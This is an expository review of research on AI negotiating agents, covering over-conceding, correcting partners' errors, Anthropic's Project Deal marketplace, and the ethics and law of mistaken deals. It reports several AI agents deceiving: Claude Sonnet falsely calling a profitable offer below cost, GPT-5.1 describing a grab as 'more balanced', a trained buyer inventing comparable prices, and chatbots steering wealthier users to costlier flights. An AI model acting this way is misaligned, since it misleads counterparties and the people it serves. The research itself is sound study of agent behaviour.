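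In one example, the seller's cost was 35 and the buyer's value was 41.4. The buyer offered 32, the seller asked for 55, and the buyer accepted, even though it had calculated in its notes that this would lose 13.6 and had decided to reject. The seller would have gained 20 without the safeguard but got nothing with it, although any price between 35 and 41.4 would have earned something for both.

With the safeguard, an error that would have cost only the partner blocks the deal. A seller that knows this has a reason to check whether the buyer can afford the price, since a mistaken acceptance is worth no more to the seller than a refusal. The profit check that Liang and Xu recommend would have the same effect on the loss-making contracts that were common among baseline models, protecting the weaker side and giving the stronger side a reason to help.

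These 13 attempts show that recent, large models can also accept a loss, and that a model can work out the right answer and still send the wrong one. They do not show how a stronger model treats a weaker one, because both sides were the same model.

### False claims and misread needs

An agent has an obvious reason to correct an error that hurts its own principal. In one shared-pool round, an agent offered its partner two gold and three wood because it was wrong about what the partner's project needed. The partner explained that the project needed one gold and six wood, and asked for three gold and nine wood. The first agent agreed and kept the three gold and three stone it wanted. The correction made the partner better off without making the first agent worse off, and the round reached the best joint reward.

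Erdogan and colleagues describe two corrections in a game where agents trade resources that they value differently. In one, GPT-5.1 claimed that no beneficial trade existed. Gemini challenged this and got a trade with the largest possible total gain. In the other, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised its own share from 26.7 to 93.3 percent. Its opponent, another copy of GPT-5.1, objected, and they reached a more even agreement. Gemini's correction increased the total gain, while the objection mostly recovered value the other side was trying to take.

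Both corrections depended on the agent seeing that the claim was wrong, which is often impossible in price negotiations. In one negotiation, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4 to GPT-5.1, which valued it at 26.6. GPT-5.1 offered 23.3 and then 25. Sonnet replied that 25 was below its cost, though it had calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private notes. GPT-5.1 then concluded in its notes that the cost was probably above 25. It made a last offer of 26, which Sonnet also rejected as below cost, and the talks failed.

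The false claim hurt both principals, since the final offer would have earned 3.6 for the seller and 0.6 for the buyer. GPT-5.1 could not have corrected the claim without knowing the true cost. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example does not prove that the claim persuaded GPT-5.1 or that Sonnet intended to deceive.

False claims may do less damage on average than this case suggests. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models in self-play, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Sellers that knew both price limits usually misled buyers that knew only their own, and the buyers tended to be slightly too trusting. Yet the informed sellers took only 28 to 42 percent of the surplus, less than they took when both sides knew both limits. The agents reached a deal in at least 97.5 percent of negotiations in every condition. Buyers would therefore have gained little by challenging every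 dubious statement, and might have put some of those deals at risk.

### Knowing when a deal is at risk

Correcting a partner gives it accurate information, and the results of Erdogan and colleagues suggest when that helps. They paired GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 in every combination, with each model playing both roles. In the price negotiations, they compared games where both agents knew only that a profitable price existed with games where both knew the exact cost and value. They scored an even split as 1, no deal as 0, and uneven splits in between.

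When the seller's cost and the buyer's value were at most 15 apart, exact information raised all six pairs' scores by 7.7 to 77.7 points out of 100. Agents can easily miss such a narrow range of acceptable prices. When the gap was more than 35, the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 scored 13.3 to 28.4 points lower with exact information, and the other three improved by less than 10 points. Exact information had less room to help in these cases, and the GPT-5.1 pairs turned fewer of their balanced offers into balanced agreements.

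Each group contained only five combinations of cost and value, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The scores also average over both role assignments, so they don't show whether either model gained at the other's expense. But the pattern fits the break-even rule, under which help is worth more when the deal is in doubt.

To apply the rule, an agent has to judge how likely the talks are to fail without its help, and current models may be poor at this. Zhang and colleagues tracked what each model believed about its simulated partner over ten rounds. For every frontier model, the errors in those beliefs stayed the same or grew as the talks went on. An agent that misjudges the risk of failure could easily concede to a partner that was about to accept anyway. It can restate the terms or ask for a missing item without estimating that risk, because it loses almost nothing by doing so even if the deal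 was safe.

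## Why a capable model concedes more than it must

An agent concedes more than it must when its partner would have settled for less. If a seller drops its price from $260 to $230 for a buyer who would have paid $250, the last $20 of the concession was unnecessary. This waste is hard to see from the offers alone, because a large concession may be part of a good plan. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, five models bargained with each other and with themselves in 15,000 price negotiations. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 gave up 55 percent of its remaining margin per round, more than any other model, yet it took 77.0 percent of the surplus, also the most. It could do this because it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. With a cost of $100, o3 would open at $304 and then drop to about $192. A seller that opened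 at $200 and gave up 43 percent of its margin, roughly Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern, would drop to $157.

There are at least five possible reasons why a model might really concede too much, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | How it would work | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced helpfulness | Training to please users leads the model to please its opponent too | Models concede more after this training and less after training on their own payoff |
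| Fear of no deal | The model treats a failed negotiation as worse than bad terms | Concessions follow rejections, and shrink when the agent has good alternatives |
| Unused knowledge | The model works out what its partner wants, then gives it away without asking for anything back | Better information about the partner does not raise the model's own payoff |
| Anchoring | The partner's opening offer pulls later offers toward it | The final price follows the opening more than it follows either side's interests |
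| Overrating the partner | The model expects a weak partner to bargain as well as a strong one | The model offers weak partners better terms than they would hold out for |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Only two, fear of reaching no deal and overestimating the partner, directly involve the partner's weakness, since a confused partner makes failure more likely and is easier to overestimate.

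### Misplaced helpfulness

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant by training it toward responses that human raters approve of. One common form of this training has a known solution. Let π₀(*x*) be the base model's probability of giving response *x*, *r*(*x*) the score that raters would give it, and β a number that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The trained model's probability is then

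π*(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*) / β).

Suppose a base model is equally likely to hold firm or to offer a compromise, raters score the compromise one point higher, and β is 0.5. The trained model will then compromise about 88 percent of the time, so a mild preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the model. The formula does not distinguish between the user and an opponent.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use this formula to explain an experiment on 120 base models and the assistants built from them. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games, such as whether to accept an offer. About 60 percent of the decisions came from people playing against language models in the GLEE games. For each decision, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to each option with what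 the person did.

The base model predicted better than the assistant in 75 of 79 pairs for the division game and 25 of 26 for price negotiation. Giving the models a selfish persona hardly changed the result. But in the first round, before the players had any history together, the assistants predicted better in both games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the training pushes models toward behavior people endorse and away from the bluffing and retaliation that develop as talks go on.

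This supports the helpfulness explanation only indirectly, because predicting what a negotiator will do is a different task from negotiating. A model could underestimate how often people retaliate and still haggle hard. A proper test would have base models and the assistants trained from them bargain for the same stakes.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence of generous offers, from a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other color. Players take turns proposing swaps, three each, and either of the other players can accept. The researchers ran the game with 216 people, then replayed it from the same starting positions with GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and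 with a purpose-built program that uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the other players' values.

The Bayesian program picks the proposal with the highest expected gain, which is its own gain from the trade times the chance that someone accepts. Suppose a player values blue chips at $0.90 and wants five. The figures below assume that the other two players' values for blue are equally likely to be anywhere in the range.

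| Proposal | Gain if accepted | Chance that someone accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 green for 5 blue | $2.00 | 69% | $1.38 |
| 8 green for 5 blue | $0.50 | 95% | $0.48 |

The generous proposal almost always succeeds but earns about a third as much. The language models tended to trade generously, sometimes offering up to five chips for each one they requested, and many of their proposals would have left them worse off. People mostly offered equal numbers of chips, and the Bayesian program asked for more chips than it gave. With three colors in play, GPT-4o's groups still captured 62 percent of the possible gains from trade, close to the human groups' 59 percent. The models' generosity mostly moved money between players, though early trades also left some players without the chips they needed for better trades later.

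Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative dialogue, a lack of feedback on results, and an aversion to unequal outcomes may explain these concessions, but they did not test any of the three. Players could not send each other messages, so the concessions weren't a by-product of polite conversation. A rejected proposal lost the player only a turn, so the models had little reason to concede just to avoid rejection. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, may have made proposals that would lose money because they miscalculated what the chips were worth. Because every group contained only one kind of player, the experiment doesn't show how a generous model would fare against a tougher one.

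### The fear of ending without a deal

An agent with good alternatives and plenty of time has less to lose if the talks fail, so it should concede less. *LLM Rationalis?* tested this with four small OpenAI models, each bargaining with a copy of itself over a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The prompt told one side either that it had other options and was in no hurry or that it was desperate. The table shows the median price in thousands of dollars when the prompts also described the house and the local market.

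| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer a lower price. Only GPT-4.1-mini showed this effect, and only for buyers. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini settled at the same price in every scenario. The effect was reversed for o4-mini, with a desperate seller getting $235,000 and a confident one $226,300.

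The paper reports that models generally conceded more when they held the advantage, but the prices support only a weaker claim, that most models ignored their advantage. The stronger claim is based on the speed of each side's fastest concession, which the researchers estimated by fitting a curve to its offers. An agent that opens far from the final price will score high on this measure even if it ends up with good terms. The backward result for o4-mini also disappeared when the prompts left out the details of the house. In that case, o4-mini settled at $225,000 in every scenario.

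These results are evidence against a calculated fear of failure as the cause, since that fear would vary with how bad failure is. A model could still have a fixed habit of treating agreement as the goal. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found signs of this in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a small model, before they trained it to bargain. In one game, two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. Qwen3-4B asked for all three packages of food, then dropped its demand to one after a single rejection. In another game, it had a target price of $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at $209 and eventually paid the full $275.

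Conceding does not reliably prevent failed deals. In the price tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals (86.4 percent) and took only 24.3 percent of the surplus. By comparison, o3 closed 98.0 percent and took 47.2 percent. If Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded to avoid losing deals, it should at least have closed more of them than its rivals.

### Knowing what the partner wants and giving it away

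*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tested whether models that know their partner's priorities use that knowledge to get something in return for concessions. The agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, color and warranty. Qwen3-235B, a much larger Alibaba model, played both sides. Each side had its own randomly drawn priorities, and in some conditions one or both also received a ranked list of the other's. The prompt told informed agents to use the list as leverage and never to give anything away for free.

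The paper reports each side's payoff on a scale from 0 (the worst possible contract) to 1 (the ideal one). The averages appear to cover only completed deals, since the reported errors would be larger if failures were included as zeros. The last two columns show each average multiplied by the agreement rate, as an estimate of the total payoff.

| Who had the other's priorities | Buyer, agreed-only | Seller, agreed-only | No deal | Buyer, total | Seller, total |
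|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's payoff in completed deals rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is the firmer result, because it is more than three times its standard error and was almost the same size when DeepSeek-R1 replaced Qwen. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, and with DeepSeek-R1 it was only 0.016. The jump in failed negotiations may also be noise, because only 5 percent of negotiations failed in a second run with no information. The experiment does establish that the list did not help the seller.

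The seller had read the buyer correctly. A separate language model compared the beliefs in the agents' private reasoning with the true priorities. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers had identified the other side's top priorities with an accuracy above 0.7, and informed sellers were also much more accurate than uninformed ones. The researchers then took the turns in which an agent moved toward what it thought its partner wanted, and measured how much the same offer improved the terms the agent itself valued most. On average, the improvement was close to zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

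Sellers lost most on terms other than price. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior did not charge for it, and the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way.

When agents had to plan a trade before every offer, naming a term to concede and a term to demand in return, the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent and the contracts were no more efficient. In one exchange, the buyer offered a larger down payment in return for a trade-in allowance of $7,000. The seller, following its own plan, offered to include accessories but cut the allowance back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the two conflicted over the allowance.

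Hua and colleagues plausibly suggest that the missing skill is predicting the partner's next move. They found that Qwen3-4B inferred the partner's preferences correctly 62 percent of the time and predicted the partner's next move correctly 54 percent of the time. Across versions of the model with different training, those that predicted the next move more accurately also got higher payoffs, while accuracy about preferences had little relation to payoff. This makes sense, because an agent decides whether to concede by judging what the partner will do if it refuses. But the result is a correlation, and other improvements in the better versions could explain both their accuracy and their payoffs.

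The car experiment is less useful for separating this explanation from the fear of no deal. The prompts told both sides that "making a deal is important" and that any deal above their limit was better than none, so some of the generosity may have come from following instructions. Helpfulness may also have played a part. Qwen's sellers moved toward what they inferred the buyer wanted, but its buyers moved away from what they inferred the seller wanted. A general tendency to please would affect both roles, while a habit learned from customer service might affect sellers more. DeepSeek-R1, however, was accommodating in both roles.

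### The pull of the opening price

In 123 of the car negotiations, the two sides ended up bargaining over the same car model, a sedan. The final price followed the first price that either side proposed, and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Anchoring on the opening price would produce this pattern, but so would bargaining without any error of judgment. If two agents open at $200 and $100 and move toward each other at the same speed, they meet at $150, and if the first opens at $300 instead, they meet at $200. Since the openings weren't assigned at random, we can't tell from the correlation which of these happened.

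Some of what looks like anchoring on the partner's opening comes from the agent's own weak opening. Hua and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-4B opened below its target price in only 3 percent of its purchases in a game based on Craigslist listings. In a second buying game, its average opening was 96 percent of the most it could pay, and 62 percent of its first messages revealed that limit or its budget. As buyers in the house sale, the small OpenAI models also opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller would take. But the prompts in the power scenarios gave $225,000 as the buyer's target, which may be why these models opened there.

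Anchoring is a poor explanation for why a capable model would be especially generous to weak partners. A weak buyer that opens near its own limit pulls the price up, which favors the stronger seller. Anchoring would cost the stronger agent money only against a partner that opens aggressively, which a weak model can do if prompted to.

### Overrating a weak partner

A strong model might offer fair terms to a weak partner because it assumes the partner will recognize a bad offer and refuse it. Shapira and colleagues found a hint that assistants make assumptions of this kind. When they compared models' predictions for simple one-round games with each game's equilibrium, the average correlation was 0.41 for assistants and 0.28 for base models. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models overestimate how rational people are. Both results are about predicting people,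 and neither shows that a model raises its offers to a weak opponent as a result.

The price tournament comes closest to testing this, because it pairs models of different strengths and some of its results are broken down by opponent. As a seller, o3 took 67.7 percent of the surplus from a copy of itself and 88.4 percent from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer. When o3 was the buyer, some sellers had costs above the most it could pay, so no deal made sense. In these cases, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5 percent of the time, but a copy of o3 never did.

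If o3 overrated its weaker partners, this did not help them. But the shares depend on how both agents bargain. o3 may make the same demands of every opponent, with only the weaker models giving in, and so could still have conceded more than it needed to. Testing this would require comparing o3's offers to different opponents, starting from the same costs and price limits.

### Training a model to concede less

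If training produces the habit, different training should be able to remove it. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the approaches that earn a higher reward, and based the reward only on the final terms. The training cut the share of camping games in which the model conceded too much from 17.3 to 13.6 percent. In the Craigslist game, where the model first learned to imitate example negotiations, the share of opening offers below its target rose from 3 to 78 percent. With the same $275 listing and $209 target, the trained model opened at $150, refused $250 and bought the item for $190.

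The clearest change came in a scheduling game, where an agent negotiates a meeting time for its principal. Training on this game taught the model that a failed negotiation is no worse than a worthless deal. Before training, it arranged a meeting in 92 percent of games, but 63 percent of all games scored zero. Afterward, it arranged a meeting in only 74 percent of games, and 35 percent of all games scored zero. Since a game without a meeting also scores zero, the share of games that ended in a meeting at the worst available time must have fallen from about 55 to 9 percent.

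The training reward may have contributed to this. For the camping game, Hua and colleagues calculated a reference score, the best result a player could get from an efficient split in which neither side would prefer the other's share. They passed each result through an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the reference score, so a poor deal earns little more than no deal. If the reference is 0.6, a deal worth 0.2 earns a reward of only 0.09, and one worth 0.6 earns 0.54.

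*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports another training experiment, with a different result. The researchers first trained two larger Qwen3 models to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Imitation made the models hold out for better terms, and reinforcement learning undid this. The smaller of the two models raised its share as a buyer against GPT-4.1 from 22.4 to 40.8 percent after imitation, then dropped to 20.4 percent after reinforcement learning. The larger model's agreement rate as a seller fell from 97.3 to 49.3 percent, then rose to 99.0 percent.

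The researchers blame the reward for these concessions. Part of it was the smaller model's share of the surplus if there was a deal and nothing otherwise, so selling below cost scored the same as walking away. The model learned to close deals because that was the only way to earn this part of the reward. When no profitable deal existed, it sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 4.0 percent of cases before training, 0.5 percent after imitation and 4.0 percent after reinforcement learning.

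Holding out did not always increase the total payoff (share multiplied by agreement rate), however. Imitation raised the smaller model's total payoff as a buyer from about 0.12 to 0.28. The larger model started at about 0.38 as a seller. Imitation raised shares by at most 40 percentage points in any condition, and the larger model lost half its deals, so it can have earned no more than about 0.39 afterward. The untrained seller's apparent over-conceding may have been close to the right policy against GPT-4.1.

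Imitation training also had opposite effects in the two projects. In the camping game, it raised the share of over-conceding games from 17.3 to 29.4 percent. Models trained this way pick up whatever habits the example negotiations contain, so training does not inherently increase or reduce over-conceding.

Training the Craigslist buyer out of the habit also led it to sometimes cite the prices of similar items. The game gave it no such information, so it must have made some of them up. Special training may matter less for newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.985 out of 1 as a buyer in the second buying game, compared with 0.727 for GPT-5.2 and 0.838 for the trained small model, so it gave up almost nothing it could have kept.

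### When warmth pays

A competition run by MIT researchers suggests that being agreeable can be a good strategy. In over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025), warm agents did better than ruthless ones. According to the summary in *LLM Rationalis?*, agents that came across as warm reached agreements more often and created more value in integrative negotiations.

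Accommodating moves aren't always mistakes, because they can raise the total value of a deal. In the car sale, giving both agents the other's priorities raised their combined payoff in completed deals from 1.096 to 1.148, because the agents gave each other more of what they wanted. The sellers' mistake was not charging for what they gave. The summary's two measures, the agreement rate and the value created, don't show how a warm agent and its partner divide that value.

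A model can also be warm without conceding. As the trained Qwen3-4B learned to concede less in the camping game, the share of its messages with polite language rose from 16 to 59 percent, and the share with firm language, such as a stated minimum, rose from 1 to 11 percent. The MIT result may therefore reflect a benefit from warmth rather than from concession.

### Linking concessions to a weaker partner

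Most of these experiments paired a model with a copy of itself, so they can show that models concede too much but not that they concede more to weaker partners. Davidson and colleagues' account of strong models helping weak ones depends on models conceding more to weaker partners. To test this, researchers could keep one strong model fixed and vary its partner, from a copy of itself down to a small model from the same company. Every pair would bargain over the same cases, in both roles and both speaking orders.

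Researchers would also need to measure waste directly. Each time the strong model conceded, they could replay the negotiation from that point many times, with the model repeating its previous offer instead. Suppose a seller with a cost of $200 drops its price from $250 to $230, and the partner accepts. If the partner accepts $250 in 70 percent of the replays and walks away in the rest, holding firm would have earned $35 on average, while conceding earned $30, so the concession wasted $5. If a weaker partner accepts $250 only half the time, holding firm would have earned $25 on average, and the concession was worth making.

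The explanations predict different patterns in this measure. If the cause is misplaced helpfulness, the strong model should waste about as much with every partner. If it fears ending without a deal, it should waste more with partners that seem likely to fail, and less when it has a good alternative. If it overrates its partner, telling it that it faces a small, weak model should reduce the waste. Researchers would have to keep the rest of the prompt identical, since a stated level of patience alone can change the split a lot. If the strong model is helping its partner at its own expense, the extra concessions should come with corrections of the partner's mistakes, and replays without those concessions should end in fewer deals.

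## What unequal agents mean for the people they represent

Most of the experiments described so far paid out points or simulated profits, so the people the agents represented gained or lost nothing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office volunteered to have agents trade their own belongings in a Slack marketplace for one week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how the agent should behave. The answers became the agent's prompt. Each person had $100 to spend, and nobody could step in once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

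Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel without telling participants how they differed. In two of them, including the one whose trades people carried out, every agent ran on Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Because models were assigned at random and every copy had the same people, goods and instructions, this is a cleaner test of a capability gap than a comparison between companies.

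### What the weaker model cost

To compare like with like, the researchers took all 782 deals from the four markets and estimated

price = item + market + 2.68 × *S* − 2.45 × *B*.

*S* is 1 if the seller's agent ran on Opus and 0 if it ran on Haiku, and *B* is defined the same way for the buyer's agent. The first two terms account for differences in value between items and in price level between markets. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

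| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Each price effect is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The two effects add up when the models differ, so by the formula an item sells for $5.13 more when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells to Opus. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. In the real market, people averaged about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each, so at that pace a person with Haiku would have lost about $14 over the week.

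These prices give no evidence that Opus agents gave up money to help Haiku agents. Anthropic also reports that items sold for an average of $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the formula's $2.45 estimate for the effect of the buyer's model, so much of it probably reflects differences in the items sold.

The price estimates may be too high. The agents chose which deals to make, and Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities. The larger number of deals is also hard to interpret, since a deal helps only if the person wanted it. One agent, working from a short interview with its owner, bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

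The experiment was small. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and they traded with colleagues at a median price of $12. The agents mostly haggled over price alone. Firms with more at stake might push harder, and other companies' models might differ by more or less than these two.

### Losing without noticing

Participants rated the fairness of their deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people whose agents get worse deals may not realize it. However, the averages could hide a difference if the two ends of the scale stood for the seller and the buyer. A person who noticed that Opus had gotten the better deal in both a sale and a purchase would then rate one deal above 4 and the other below, and the two ratings could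 still average 4.

The researchers also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. That split could easily be chance, but a group this small could also miss a real preference. If 70 percent of all such people preferred Opus, a standard test on 28 of them would detect it only about half the time. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, and somewhat better evidence that the difference isn't obvious. These people also saw all four results before ranking them, whereas a principal outside an experiment sees only one.

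Telling an agent to bargain harder did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After the researchers adjusted for asking price, the gain shrank to about $1 and could have been chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less.

Anthropic repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each gave away a book and had an agent trade for another. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, 201 people took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and half were also told to make sure that everyone went home with a book. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher, while moving from Haiku to Opus raised the score by 0.12. However, the score used Claude's ranking of the books, and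 the agents' rankings matched their owners' on only 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An agent that won a book it ranked higher had therefore often won one its owner liked less. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded.

### When other people's agents make better offers

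A strong agent can also benefit people who don't use one. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played the three-player chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same Gemini 2.5 Flash agent. As an advisor, it recommended a move; as a coach, it commented on the player's own plan; and as a delegate, it made the move without asking. Players decided at every turn whether to use the help.

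Groups that could delegate to an AI agent obtained about 62 percent of the best possible gain, compared with 53.7 percent for earlier groups without AI. Groups with the advisor or the coach did little better than the earlier groups. In the delegate games, people who never used the agent for a proposal did best.

| Player | Average share of the best possible group gain |
|---|---|
| In a group without AI | 0.179 |
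| In a delegate game, used the agent for proposals | 0.201 |
| In a delegate game, did not use it for proposals | 0.218 |

The benefit seems to have come from the delegate proposing larger and more lopsided trades than people usually do. These trades gave both sides more of what they valued. Players who accepted a delegate's offer gained more than players who accepted other offers. The delegate's own user gained slightly less per trade on average, which Zhu, Thain and colleagues describe as a concession to get the trade accepted.

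This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the 2024 picture of a strong agent that helps others and ends up behind them. But the users still did better than people with no agent, so the help wasn't a sacrifice. The players also couldn't send messages, which rules out correction or coaching as the cause. The result differs from Project Deal's mainly because a good chip trade can benefit both players, while a better price for a folding bike helps one side at the other's expense.

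The evidence is suggestive at best, because neither the group gain nor the gain to non-users was statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of help at once. Non-users also chose not to delegate, so they may have been better players to begin with. The other games are somewhat at odds with this explanation, since people who declined the advisor scored only 0.162 and people who declined the coach scored 0.191.

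### Who gets the stronger agent

The best agents already cost money. Clubic reports that OpenAI reserves its "dots", personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, for subscribers to its Pro and Business Premium plans, and that Meta charges people who use its Muse agent beyond a free allowance. Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the MIT negotiation competition, told the Financial Times that these agents could help people who have never had the time or money for a professional negotiator. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, she also warned that they could widen existing gaps if the most advanced ones go mainly to the wealthy.

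*When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, raises a different concern, a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses. In the Project Deal estimates, for example, the price rises by $2.68 if the seller moves from Haiku to Opus and falls by $2.45 if the buyer then does the same. Both have paid for a better model, and the price has risen by only 23 cents. They could still come out ahead if the better models find deals that weaker ones would miss, as flagship models did in the supply-contract games.

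A person may also have good reasons to choose a weak agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe users as weighing the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. Someone clearing out a closet might happily lose $14 to avoid a week of haggling, but they would need to know about the loss to make that choice sensibly.

### Should an agent correct an error in its principal's favor?

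The argument for silence is that an agent should advance its principal's interest, and pointing out an error that hurts only the other side gives money away. In the earlier example, where a confused seller accepts 35 for goods that cost it 40, the buyer's principal gains 25 if its agent keeps quiet and 10 if it speaks up.

Serving a principal well can mean more than getting a good price. One Project Deal participant asked Claude to remember that the trades were with coworkers, so "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". An agent that exploited a colleague's confused agent would have served him badly. Principals also can't assume that an agent will act in their interest. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* describes tests by Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University in which 8 of 13 models steered richer users toward more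 expensive products. Even when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights to richer users that cost $208 more on average.

An agent gives up money by correcting a partner's error if the partner would otherwise have accepted a loss and closed the deal. Staying silent is then right only if the agent owes the other side nothing, a view most professional and corporate codes reject. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, separates the principals Claude works for from other people whose interests it should still consider. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing its interests. According to a passage in the essay *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, Claude should be courteous to other parties' AI agents if they are courteous, but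 need not follow their instructions.

Honesty doesn't settle whether an agent should point out the other side's mistake. A buyer's agent that keeps its price limit private isn't lying, and neither is one that says nothing while the seller miscalculates. It would be lying if the seller asked "So 35 covers my costs?" and it said yes, knowing that was false. Harvard's Program on Negotiation's *Questions of Ethics in Negotiation* offers broader tests, such as whether you would want others to treat you this way and whether you would be comfortable seeing your actions in a newspaper. A principal who would be uncomfortable seeing the deal in a newspaper has a reason to want the error corrected, even if the agent never lied.

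The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to be truthful to the other side but generally impose no duty to volunteer facts. In a 1986 opinion, however, the association concluded that a lawyer should speak up on noticing that the other side's lawyer has accidentally left an agreed term out of the final contract. The same distinction applies easily to AI agents. An agent would correct a document that misstates what the two sides agreed, but would not have to help a partner that agreed to a poor price.

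Self-interest can also favor correction, because the other side may contest a deal that rests on a mistake. Suppose that the seller who accepted 35 contests the sale with probability *q*, and that the buyer then loses its gain of 25 and spends 20 on the dispute. Silence is worth

25 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q*,

which falls below the 10 from correcting the error once *q* is above one third. If a dispute costs nothing beyond the lost gain, *q* has to exceed 60 percent.

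Repeated dealings work the same way. Suppose the seller has an even chance of discovering the error and, if it does, stops trading, which loses the buyer future deals worth 10 each. By staying silent, the buyer gains 15 now but expects to lose 5 on each future deal, so it does better by correcting the error if it expects more than three of them. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, a paper on business ethics, argues more generally that some social and institutional arrangements promote honesty by making it easier to trust the other side.

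The threat of a dispute or a lost customer deters an agent only if the other side notices it got a bad deal, and in Project Deal the people who lost out mostly seemed not to notice. Such threats may stop an agent from exploiting glaring errors but do little to prevent a steady loss of a few dollars per deal.

### What the law does with a mistaken deal

Older law covers many cases in which AI models transact on people's behalf. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet", which is fair as a description of rules written specifically for them. In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a program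 as a tool of whoever uses it. If a tenant's agent accepts a bad lease, the tenant is probably bound by it unless another rule releases them.

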